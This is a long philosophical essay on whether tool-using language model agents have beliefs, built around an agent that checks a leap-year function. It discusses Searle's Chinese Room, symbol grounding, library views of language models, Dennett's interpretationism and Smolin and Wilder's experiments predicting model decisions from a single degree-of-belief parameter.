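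He separates the model from the system around it. The model is still a sequence predictor and has no more access to the world than before. Talk of belief becomes more compelling only for the whole system, and even then he advises caution. When his character Alice looks at Wikipedia and confirms that Burundi is south of Rwanda, she does more than update a model of word sequences in her head. The change in her reflects her nature as a language-using animal who shares a world and an evolutionary history with other language users. An AI system lacks that background, so the case for saying it has beliefs is weak.

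Alice and the system read the same page, so information about the border reaches both of them by the same steps up to that point. Shanahan himself lists looking things up on Wikipedia among the ordinary ways people check what they say. His objection must therefore be to the reader rather than to the page being relayed text. Better tools wouldn't fully answer that objection, because a thermometer or a Python interpreter doesn't give a system an evolutionary history.

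Other parts of the paper suggest that the kind of check also matters to him. He mentions calculators and programming environments only in a footnote, but he considers a system that forms hypotheses about a picture and verifies them against the picture, perhaps by asking a person. The system then retrains its language model not to repeat the false ones. He thinks talk of belief would perhaps be less problematic there. The date agent fits most of this pattern. It forms a hypothesis about a function and tests it on the function, but the correction goes into the transcript and the repaired file, and the model isn't retrained.

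### Libraries and newly coined names

A library can hold an accurate atlas without believing anything about Burundi. Several researchers think language models are the same general kind of technology as libraries. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On his own site, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the group, called the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on the same work and treats it as a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

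Farrell and colleagues contrast the models with people and other animals, who can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, and revise those models as evidence accumulates. Tools are meant to add roughly these abilities. The paper acknowledges that some AI systems, in robotics for example, attempt such things, but says they are very far from human abilities. Its argument that models "have no conception of truth and falsity" is about systems that sample and generate text. It doesn't discuss an agent that runs a function, finds its first answer wrong and changes it.

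Goddu, Noë and Thompson give a blunter version in *LLMs don't know anything*, a short letter in a cognitive science journal. They write that a map doesn't know the way home, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. Their best argument is about coloured lights on a wall that cycle through green, yellow and red. You can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would change the sequence. They hold that people learn what it is to make something happen by acting, and that no amount of prediction can teach it.

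A text-only model is like somebody who can only watch the traffic lights, while an agent with tools can, at least sometimes, press the button at the crossing. The date agent got `True`, changed one line and got `False`, so it had evidence about what changes the result as well as about what comes next. Goddu and colleagues would reply that the agent isn't acting at all, because models perform people's tasks and have none of their own. That is a separate argument about goals, and the traffic light example doesn't support it.

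In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald develop the library view, which they call "bibliotechnism", and then find a problem for it. On this view, language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must come from meaning that people put into the training text. The word "Shakespeare" in the 423rd copy of a biography refers to the poet because a causal chain links it to the author who wrote the original. Even on a page photocopied by accident, the word still refers to him.

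New sentences can inherit meaning as well. A program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had written it before, but it means something because both the name and the grammar come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern models do something like this on a much larger scale, and their rough test is counterfactual. A model trained on intelligible text generates intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would generate gibberish. This test has the same form as the one for tool results, but with intelligibility in place of truth, so a model can inherit meaning and still get Shakespeare's birth year wrong.

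The problem arises when a model coins a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was active in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the name couldn't have got its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and discusses parts that didn't exist until it drew them.

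A defender of the library view could look for the missing human link elsewhere. The ratings people give a model's answers during training are a weak candidate, because models trained without them can probably coin names about as well. The makers' intentions are a better one. A very precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends an answer of this kind, on which a model's outputs get their meaning from design intention. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one to estimate how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.

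The user's intentions don't explain this either, since a random process might happen to generate the same request. The remaining option is the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising. But they worry that appealing to the reader would count too many things as uses of words. If a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day, a listener could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frog would not have used a word.

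The problem disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, because it can then introduce new names as people do, by intending to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models do have beliefs and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand the terms. They also have some sympathy for accepting the library view and denying that the new names refer. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because the description of Marion Starlight is detailed enough for a reader to identify Robespierre whether or not the name refers to him.

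Neither of these cases involves a tool, so if the argument succeeds, even a text-only model has beliefs. Produced results raise a different problem for the library view, which traces content back to human writing, because `True` has no human original. A defender can easily answer this by drawing on Lederman and Mahowald's discussion. Smoke "means" fire in a sense that requires only a reliable connection, not language, and they ask what could play the part of the fire for text that a model generates. For a tool result, a good answer is the function's behaviour. So the defender can say that an agent is a library with a thermometer on the wall. Some of what the library contains now depends directly on the weather, but the library still has no beliefs about the weather.

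### Believing what one is told

Most people who believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda have been to neither country. They read it or heard it. If relayed text can't support belief, then hardly anybody believes anything about Burundi, which is absurd. The same argument applies to reference, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and some philosophers think that language models inherit reference in much the same way. The causal accounts of belief discussed below address whether a long chain through other people's text is the right kind of chain to support belief.

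The reply works for one belief at a time, but it is less clear that it works for all of them together. Somebody who reads about Burundi has also reached places by following maps, caught friends in mistakes, and looked out of the window when the forecast was wrong. This contact gives them a sense of which sources to trust, and something to fall back on when sources disagree. Shanahan explicitly applies his requirement to what must be in place before a system has any beliefs at all, not to any specific belief.

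Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who defend the view that language models' words can refer to things, imagine a person who has only testimony. Izzy has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and reaches the world only through text on a screen. They argue that his words can refer to things outside. Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but points out that Izzy can't perceive, measure or change any of those things. If he reads that it is raining and the rain then stops, he will find out only if somebody types it. The case is weak support for the claim that a network has beliefs. We naturally say that Izzy believes it is raining, but he is human, and it is hard to say how much of that reaction comes from his access to text and how much from our picturing a human mind.

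Testimony also differs from training text in that you usually know who told you something, and you can ask how they know or hold them responsible if it turns out to be false. Reynolds argues that a text-trained model receives what this practice produces without taking part in it. Training preserves the general patterns of what people write better than it preserves who wrote what and on what grounds. This would explain why models that know a subject well still make up quotations and references. Search does better, since a web page usually comes with an address and often with an author and a date. Text relayed by a tool is therefore closer to ordinary testimony than anything in the model's weights, and the agent can at least compare one source with another.

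The agent could check the README's testimony about the date function by running the function, and the run outweighed the README. A person does the same by looking out of the window after hearing the forecast. For Burundi, an agent with a search engine and a Python interpreter can collect more pages and see if they agree, but it can't check them against the country itself. Reynolds holds that corrective control is limited in this way, target by target, so an agent that can check its claims about software may still be unable to check its claims about geography.

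In practice, people can't check most of their beliefs about geography either, so the difference between people and models may lie in what people have learned from checking other things. A programmer who has been misled by too many README files learns to run the code first, and becomes warier of other people's assurances in general. An agent could pick up a similar habit during a session, and training could make it last. Developers could test whether wariness learned from software carries over to a web page about Burundi, as a person's might.

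## Deciding whether tool results are only more symbols

No human wrote the `True` that the date function returned, but the model receives it as tokens in a sequence, just like a sentence from the README. Some philosophers think that a system that only handles tokens can't have beliefs, wherever the tokens come from, including a running program. This objection is much older than language models, and most people know it through the Chinese Room thought experiment.

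### The room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? People answer no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it stored a general description of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle tested the claim by imagining that he did the program's work himself:

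1. Searle, who reads no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules pick out symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules about which Chinese symbols to hand back in response.
4. Without his knowing it, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call what he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".
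5. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.

The man in Searle's room also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those. To people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands the English story about a hamburger, while he doesn't even know that the Chinese story mentions one. The computer has nothing that he lacks when he answers in Chinese, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

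The conclusion covers belief as well as understanding, because a belief must be about something, and Searle holds that running a program is never enough by itself to make a state be about anything. He scorned the computer scientist John McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that something thinks merely because it runs the right program.

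### Cameras, motors and tool calls

In what Searle calls the robot reply, researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and letting the program control them. They argued that the robot would then see, walk and hammer nails, or do something very like it, and so would really understand. *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning behind this reply, which is that the symbols get their meaning from causal relations to the things they apply to.

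Searle answers that the reply concedes his point by adding causal relations with the outside world to the handling of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He still matches shapes and understands no more than before.

Searle's story fits the date agent almost without changes. Suppose the man has the network's weights on paper and English instructions for the arithmetic. Every token has a number. He receives a long list of these numbers, multiplies and adds as instructed, and writes down the number of the next token. One string of numbers that he hands out happens to be a request to run the date check on 29 February 2100. The number for `True` comes back, and he goes on calculating. A later string changes a line in a file. He has now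 found and repaired a bug without knowing that his numbers have anything to do with a program or a calendar. If the function had been correct, he would have received a different number and done different calculations, but he would have understood no more about them.

Searle concludes only that a program is never enough by itself, and an agent that runs functions on a real computer is more than a program by itself. To deny that the agent has beliefs, he must also claim that its connections to the world add nothing. His only support for this is that the man inside the robot doesn't know about the robot's connections. So the case against tools depends on whether the man's ignorance is evidence about the whole system.

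### The dictionary that leads only to itself

Ten years later the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, restated the worry without the man in the room. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up one meaningless string and find only more of them. This would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, using a language they already know and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and that any system with nothing but symbols is in that position. The grounding problem is how symbols could come to mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who read them.

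Harnad's own solution starts from the senses. A person who can use the word "horse" can tell horses apart and can tell a horse from a donkey, because she has learned which features of the shapes on her retina reliably distinguish horses. The word names that learned category, and words for more complicated things are combinations of such names. A sensor alone isn't enough, since Harnad says that the image in a camera doesn't mean the object in front of it.

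Harnad was attacking "symbol systems" that follow explicit rules, and he argues that neural networks don't qualify, so strictly speaking his target doesn't include language models. He even thought networks might learn the categories that ground symbols. But a text-only network still gets only arbitrary tokens, so it seems to be stuck in the same dictionary, where symbols are defined only by other symbols. Philosophers now discuss this version as the "vector grounding problem".

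Van Duijn and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that applies the worry to language models. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It copes with small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear. An agent is better placed than the octopus, at least with some words. If it deletes a file and then can't open it, it has had feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". It can also sort things into categories by trying them, for instance by running a hundred date functions to see which accept 29 February 2100. This resembles Harnad's example of telling horses from donkeys. He might still refuse to count it as grounding, because each trial gives the agent another string rather than anything like a shape on a retina.

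Some words may not need this treatment. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, as with "prime number" or "quark". "Leap year" is probably another example. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 saw a few examples of direction words in a small grid world, written out as text. It could then use direction words it hadn't been shown, even when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So the model may be more like the decipherer than the child with only a dictionary, in that it already has most of the structure and needs a few ties to the world to fix what the words mean. Tool results could supply some of those ties. Harnad could fairly object that the grid world was also text, so the examples tied the words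 only to more symbols.

### The man isn't the believer

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. For an agent, what understands might be the session or the whole system, rather than the network's arithmetic.

Searle has the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head, even outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle finds it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, make up a system that does. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it processes information.

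Searle's memorising reply is weaker when the model has tools. The man can memorise the weights and the transcript, but the computer that runs the date function has to stay outside him. If he works out the function's result in his head, he has gone back to reading the code. Searle can say that the function was never part of the agent, so the man contains all of the agent. But then the agent's connection to the function runs outside the man's head, and the robot reply was about that connection. The man's ignorance of the connection is weak evidence that it makes no difference.

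We also can't easily trust our reactions to such a man. We can picture not knowing Chinese, but we can't picture carrying out billions of multiplications per token, so our sense that nothing in there could understand may come from imagining something much simpler. That removes one reason to deny that the system understands, but it doesn't give us a reason to say that it does. Searle is right that pointing to the system only identifies a candidate for understanding, and the stomach example shows that a candidate must meet some further condition.

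### Nerve signals are coded too

The retina turns light into electrical spikes before sending signals to the brain, and at any moment a nerve fibre either fires or doesn't. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, mention these spikes when answering the objection that digital environments carry too little information. But the spikes also bear on the objection that tool results are only more symbols. If information could not have meaning because it arrived in code, nobody would have a belief about anything they had seen.

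Searle had an answer to this as well. He imagines a program that copies each firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. The man now runs the program by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that copying the pattern of firings reproduces only the brain's "formal shadow" and leaves out its power to cause mental states, which is what matters. He doesn't say which physical properties give the brain this power. He leaves that question to science, and compares it to whether photosynthesis could run on some chemistry other than chlorophyll's.

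The nerve reply therefore defeats only the argument that tokens can't mean anything because they are a code. It doesn't show that a code means something when a program processes it. Harnad could add that spikes from the retina keep some of the shape of the horse, whereas the token `True` bears no resemblance to a faulty function. But a programmer who reads `True` on her screen also gets an arbitrary word, and she comes to believe something about the function. Harnad would explain this by what she had already learned. The dispute is then about what the reader of a tool result has learned before, rather than the form of the result.

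### The connection matters more than the format

Another reply to Searle is that symbols get their meaning from what causes them, whether or not anyone inside the system knows the causes. People can refer to Peano without knowing how his name reached them, and in the same way the man's symbols could be about the things in front of the camera even if he doesn't know they come from a camera. On this view, `True` differs from a random token because it depends on the function, and its format doesn't matter.

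Harnad credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with an early version of this reply, on which symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. The objection is fair, because if any causal link would do, a thermostat's switch would have beliefs about the room, and a text-only model would already have been in contact with everything that shaped its training data. The reply gives a reason not to dismiss tool results just because they arrive as symbols, but it is incomplete until somebody says which causal relations count, as causal accounts of belief try to do.

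### Whether interaction solves the problem

Ma and Narayanan claim that interaction solves the Chinese Room, and that an agent needs no body for it. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on things outside the symbols. They argue that a digital agent can have this, and imagine one that browses the internet, writes its own tools and earns money by selling code fixes. Their Chinese Room is a program that translates into Chinese with a dictionary and knows nothing about the language. They say interaction helps because an agent can change its surroundings and learn about cause and effect from the feedback. Their evidence is that language models perform much better with tools. They cite Toolformer, a model that taught itself to call tools, and ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

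Ma and Narayanan describe Searle's room loosely. The man in it isn't translating, and a dictionary from Chinese into a language he knew would have told him what some of the symbols meant. A bigger difficulty is that Searle's paper already considers a robot that interacts with its surroundings. Its program receives symbols from a camera and sends out symbols that move its legs, and Searle claims that none of this helps it understand. Ma and Narayanan don't discuss that part of his argument. They also insist that an agent is independent of its hardware, so that the same computation could run on any machine. Searle relies on the same assumption when he has a man with a rule book carry out the computation.

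Better performance with tools doesn't settle whether a system's symbols mean anything to it. If the man in Searle's Chinese room had a Python interpreter, he would answer questions about 29 February 2100 correctly more often, but he would know no more about leap years than before. Searle assumed from the start that the man's answers were perfect, so better answers can't count against his argument. This is awkward for Ma and Narayanan, who hold elsewhere in their paper that language models learned to imitate human writing well enough to pass the Turing test without any grounding. If fluent conversation doesn't show that a system's symbols mean anything to it, a higher score on a test with tools shouldn't show it either.

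Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, has the same problem when he takes the success of neural networks as evidence against Searle. His more interesting argument is against Searle's assumption of a complete gap between handling symbols by shape and grasping their meaning. Havlík thinks even the simplest rule-following needs a little meaning, since the system must identify a mark as a particular symbol in a particular place. That may be so, but the man in Searle's room can do this with symbols he doesn't understand. Similarly, a model could recognise `True` as the token `True` without taking it to be about a date function.

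Interaction might still matter to meaning, since it gives an agent evidence about causes that a passive observer lacks. But the number of tasks an agent completes doesn't show whether interaction gives its symbols content. A researcher would need other evidence, such as what the agent's internal states respond to and how it uses them. Ma and Narayanan also leave open whether text alone can ground a model's words. If it can, models don't need tools for grounding.

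### Denying that there is a problem

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the debate should start from what ChatGPT does, not from a theory of how words connect to things. We were certain that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had such a theory, and every such theory is still controversial. So nobody should use one to show that people can't talk about Paris, and Cappelen and Dever say the same about ChatGPT. It tells people that Paris is the capital of France, so it can talk about Paris, so it must meet whatever conditions that requires, and philosophers can then work out what those conditions are. Cappelen and Dever advise ignoring the Chinese Room and octopus thought experiments, because a few theorists' reactions to them are almost no evidence compared with billions of real conversations in which users took ChatGPT to understand them.

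One objection that matters especially for tools is Shanahan's, that a believer must be able to update on evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that many people update badly and still have beliefs, and that ChatGPT can update anyway. They told it that someone had drawn a marble at random from a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence that the marble was red dropped to zero.

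The other objection is that a model has no causal connection to the marbles, only to text about them. They answer that being told a fact is a way of encountering it. The model's contact with the world passes through what people write, just as ours passes through our sense organs. The model learned from language that was in contact with the world, and they compare this to "wearing gloves to get a better grip".

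The date agent checks one source against another when it runs the function after reading the README. Cappelen and Dever don't think a believer needs several kinds of evidence. They argue that more testimony can relieve doubts about one piece of testimony, and that someone who doubts all evidence won't be satisfied by a second kind. They are right about such a sceptic, but a second kind of evidence can settle ordinary doubts, as running the function did for the claim in the README. Cappelen and Dever can accept this and reply that it concerns how well informed a believer is, and that the model was already a believer before it had any tools.

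The argument depends on whether those billions of conversations are data. When we judge that other people understand, we can draw on our own case as well as their behaviour, but with ChatGPT we have only behaviour. The people outside Searle's room would have reported, just as confidently, that whoever was inside understood Chinese. Cappelen and Dever answer that the man in the room is nothing like ChatGPT, which can write essays, translate between hundreds of languages and help plan a trip. But these are differences in performance, and Searle stipulated performance as good as a native speaker's. People who knew the technology also disagreed about whether such models could understand. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey only about half of researchers on language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey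 predates ChatGPT, and its results might be different now, but it makes "understands" look more like a disputed judgement than an observation.

### What each side has to give up

The disagreement comes down to four claims that can't all be true:

- The agent believes that the date function is faulty.
- Nothing has a belief unless its symbols mean something to it.
- A person could do all of the network's arithmetic by hand without understanding the symbols.
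- If that person doesn't understand them, they mean nothing to any system that runs on the same arithmetic, whatever it is connected to.

Searle denies that the agent has beliefs, so he must also reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by what plays those roles. *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies functionalism as his wider target. His position makes it hard to judge actual systems. He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with mental states until we found out that it ran on a formal program. Behaviour therefore can't settle whether an agent has beliefs, and since Searle doesn't say what gives brains their special powers, there is nothing else to test for.

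Cappelen and Dever reject the last claim. To do so, they must accept that a theory of how symbols get their meaning can never overturn the impression that a system understands, even if it is otherwise the best theory available. They must also give up the idea that tools made the difference to whether the system understands.

Anyone who thinks that tools made the difference also has to reject the last claim, but only for systems with the right connections. The text-only model must still lack the contact that belief requires, or tools weren't needed. This position needs a causal relation that the agent has to the date function once it runs the check, but that the text-only model doesn't have to anything through its training text. The relation must also be one that the thermostat lacks.

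## Judging by whether beliefs make sense of what the agent does

Interpretationists can put off the search for that causal relation because they start from what a system does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a current statement of the view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". So the date agent believes that the function is faulty if we can predict what it does by supposing that it believes this and wants to give the user a correct answer, whether or not we find anything inside the network that resembles the belief.

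Dennett and Davidson did much to shape this approach, but they disagree about how much of a system's surroundings an interpreter has to see. Dennett asks only whether attributing beliefs to the system predicts its behavior correctly. Davidson thinks nobody can tell what a belief is about without seeing what in the world causes it, so tools matter much more on his view.

### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance as a series of steps. We decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, then work out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. People do this all the time, and usually well. Dennett imagines someone listening to Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that the boss is coming to dinner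 within the hour and asks the caller to bring wine. The listener can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who tracked every particle could make the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and the listener's success would look like magic to him.

Dennett concludes that belief is an objective matter. We can choose whether to use the method, but whether it works is a fact about the system. Any system whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer.

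Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. An agent's experience includes tool results, so after the run the rule credits the agent with the truth about 29 February 2100. The rule leaves out false beliefs, which he explains as arising from true ones. For example, an agent that has opened only the README wrongly believes that the function is right because it has the true belief that the README describes it that way.

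By this standard, even a thermostat just barely qualifies as a believer. We might say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so Dennett says only that it believes the A is too F, and that to make the A more F it should do K. If an engineer attached the same device to a water tank or a train, the same states would regulate the water level or the train's speed. Nothing in the thermostat favours one of these readings over the others.

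Dennett then connects the device to more of the world by giving it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition the device becomes less suited to running anything except a heating system, so fewer interpretations of its states fit. Eventually we can't imagine another job it could do, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from the plain thermostat to a system that represents its surroundings.

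The additions are much like tools. The ear gives the device information relayed by somebody else, the eye is a sensor, and buying fuel is an action with effects outside the device.

### Which function the belief is about

Suppose the user pastes the date function into a conversation with a text-only model, and the model answers that the function wrongly accepts 29 February 2100. An interpreter who credits the model with a belief has to say which function the belief is about. It might be the file on the user's disk, the text in her message, any function that tests only for divisibility by 4, or an imaginary function in a programming exercise. These readings all predict the model's answer equally well, just as temperature, water level and speed all fit the thermostat.

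Suppose the model now has a tool that runs the file on the disk, and the user repaired that file an hour ago but pasted an old copy. The run returns `False`. The agent's next action helps separate the readings, as does what it would do if the file were still faulty and the run returned `True`.

| What the belief might be about | Answer from the pasted code | If the run returns `False` | If the run returns `True` |
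|---|---|---|---|
| The file on the disk | Fits | Predicts that the agent withdraws its answer | Predicts that it edits the file and runs it again |
| The pasted text | Fits | Predicts that the agent keeps its answer | Gives no reason to edit the file |
| Any function with that test | Fits | Predicts that the agent keeps its answer | Gives no reason to edit the file |
| An imaginary function | Fits | Predicts that the agent keeps its answer | Gives no reason to edit the file |

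We expected the value `True` on every reading, so getting it rules none of them out. To rule any out, we need the agent's behaviour, including what it would have done if the value had been different. If the agent gets `False` and reports that the pasted version has the fault but the file doesn't, the interpreter has reason to credit it with a belief about each. A text-only model could produce the same report if the user ran the file herself and typed in the result, but then the interpreter would be relying on the user to keep the model's states in line with the file.

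Even after the agent runs the code, its belief might be about a copy of the user's files, because many scaffolds run code on a separate copy. Dennett considers the same problem for a thermostat, and answers that its belief is about the boiler it controls, because the two are attached. By this reasoning, the agent's belief is about the copy, at least until the agent does something that connects it to the original.

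Another reading is harder to rule out: the model holds no view about any function and is only working out what a careful programmer would write next. Tools can't exclude this, because a careful programmer would also run the check, change her mind on seeing `False` and repair the file on seeing `True`. Dennett doesn't need to exclude it, because to predict what she would write, we first have to ask what she would believe about the function, and we can then use that belief to predict the agent's behaviour as well as hers. On his view, having the belief is nothing more than being predictable in this way. Searle would reject the view for this reason.

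The agent would also behave as before if its computer were replaced by a simulation that returned all the right strings. Dennett accepts that no number of connections rules out every alternative in principle. He cites Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except for some difference that nobody could detect, such as the chemistry of what people there call water. You wouldn't notice if you woke up there, and a thermostat moved from a boiler to a tank would keep working the same way. But Twin Earth has to match Earth in almost every detail to fool you, whereas the thermostat would work the same in very different surroundings. An agent with a file editor and a search engine is harder to fool than one with a single function to call, because a simulation would have to make the results from both tools agree.

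### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

Dennett sees no magic moment at which a system starts to have beliefs, so on his account having tools can't be what turns a non-believer into a believer. A text-only model already counts as a believer if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder measured something close to this.

The researchers asked nine language models about unknown yes-or-no facts in three settings. In one, the model read a profile of a person from an American health survey and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.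 Each setting had 500 cases, and the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions about each case. For three of them, the model had to say how likely the fact was, as a number, as a range or in words. For the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

The hypothesis was that one hidden number for each case, $z$, could explain all 16 answers. This number lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the researchers assumed that

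$$\log \frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{1 - P(a_j = 1 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Each kind of question has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which set how high the belief must be before the model says yes and how sharply its answers switch. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. These restrictions matter because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if nothing limited how it turned into answers.

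Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has the disease. A bet that wins $r$ points if she has it and loses one point if she doesn't has an expected gain of

$$rp - (1 - p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is greater than $1/(r+1)$. With $r = 2$ the threshold is a third, and with $r = 19$ it is 5 per cent. The researchers presented the same choice as a bet, as an instruction to screen anyone above the threshold, and as a statement that missing a sick patient costs $r$ times as much as screening a healthy one. A coherent believer who cares only about average results should treat the three alike.

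After fitting the formula to some of the cases, the researchers took new ones, inferred $z$ from the model's answers to the three likelihood questions, and predicted its 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time (concordance), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers ($R^2$). Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

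A harder test was to fit the formula on two settings and two ways of presenting the choice, then predict decisions in the remaining setting, presented in the remaining way. Predictions stayed accurate for the best models but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Because their answers still rose and fell with a common number, Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

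The model had no tools in any of these settings. The patient profiles, game transcripts and study materials were all text in the prompt, and the model answered each question once. So the predictive success that interpretationists ask for came without tools, and anyone who accepts their standard has good reason to say that the best models already have beliefs. The word "sufficiently" in Goldstein and Lederman's statement leaves open how good the predictions have to be, and Smolin and Wilder don't propose a cut-off. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave tasks with more than one step for future work, and in one of the experiments on agents discussed later, what agents say doesn't match what they do.

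The hidden number also doesn't settle what the belief is about. Suppose two people in the health survey had identical profiles and only one had kidney disease. The model would have no basis for treating them differently, so we could read its state equally well as a belief about either person or about anyone with that profile. A model that could order a blood test would respond to the two people differently. On Dennett's account, then, tools narrow down what a belief is about when there was already reason to speak of a belief.

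Smolin and Wilder also examined how beliefs shift while a model reasons. For 30 cases in each setting, they had two models each reason about the case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Two sessions with the same weights and the same patient profile could therefore end up with different degrees of belief, which fits the idea that the session is the believer. Answers from one session still usually helped to predict decisions in another, though often less well than answers from the same session did.

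This drift happened without any new information about the patient. Repeating the experiment with a tool relevant to the question would test the earlier guess that a tool result keeps a model's answers steadier.

### When prediction is too easy

A common complaint about interpretationism is that it lets us attribute beliefs to anything. Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern. If we suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit, so the method gave us no new power to predict anything.

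*AI Wellbeing* distinguishes "pure" interpretationism, which says that a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, from "supplemented" versions that add further conditions. Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The lectern doesn't meet this condition, and a plain thermostat hardly does, since an engineer can understand the whole mechanism without mentioning beliefs.

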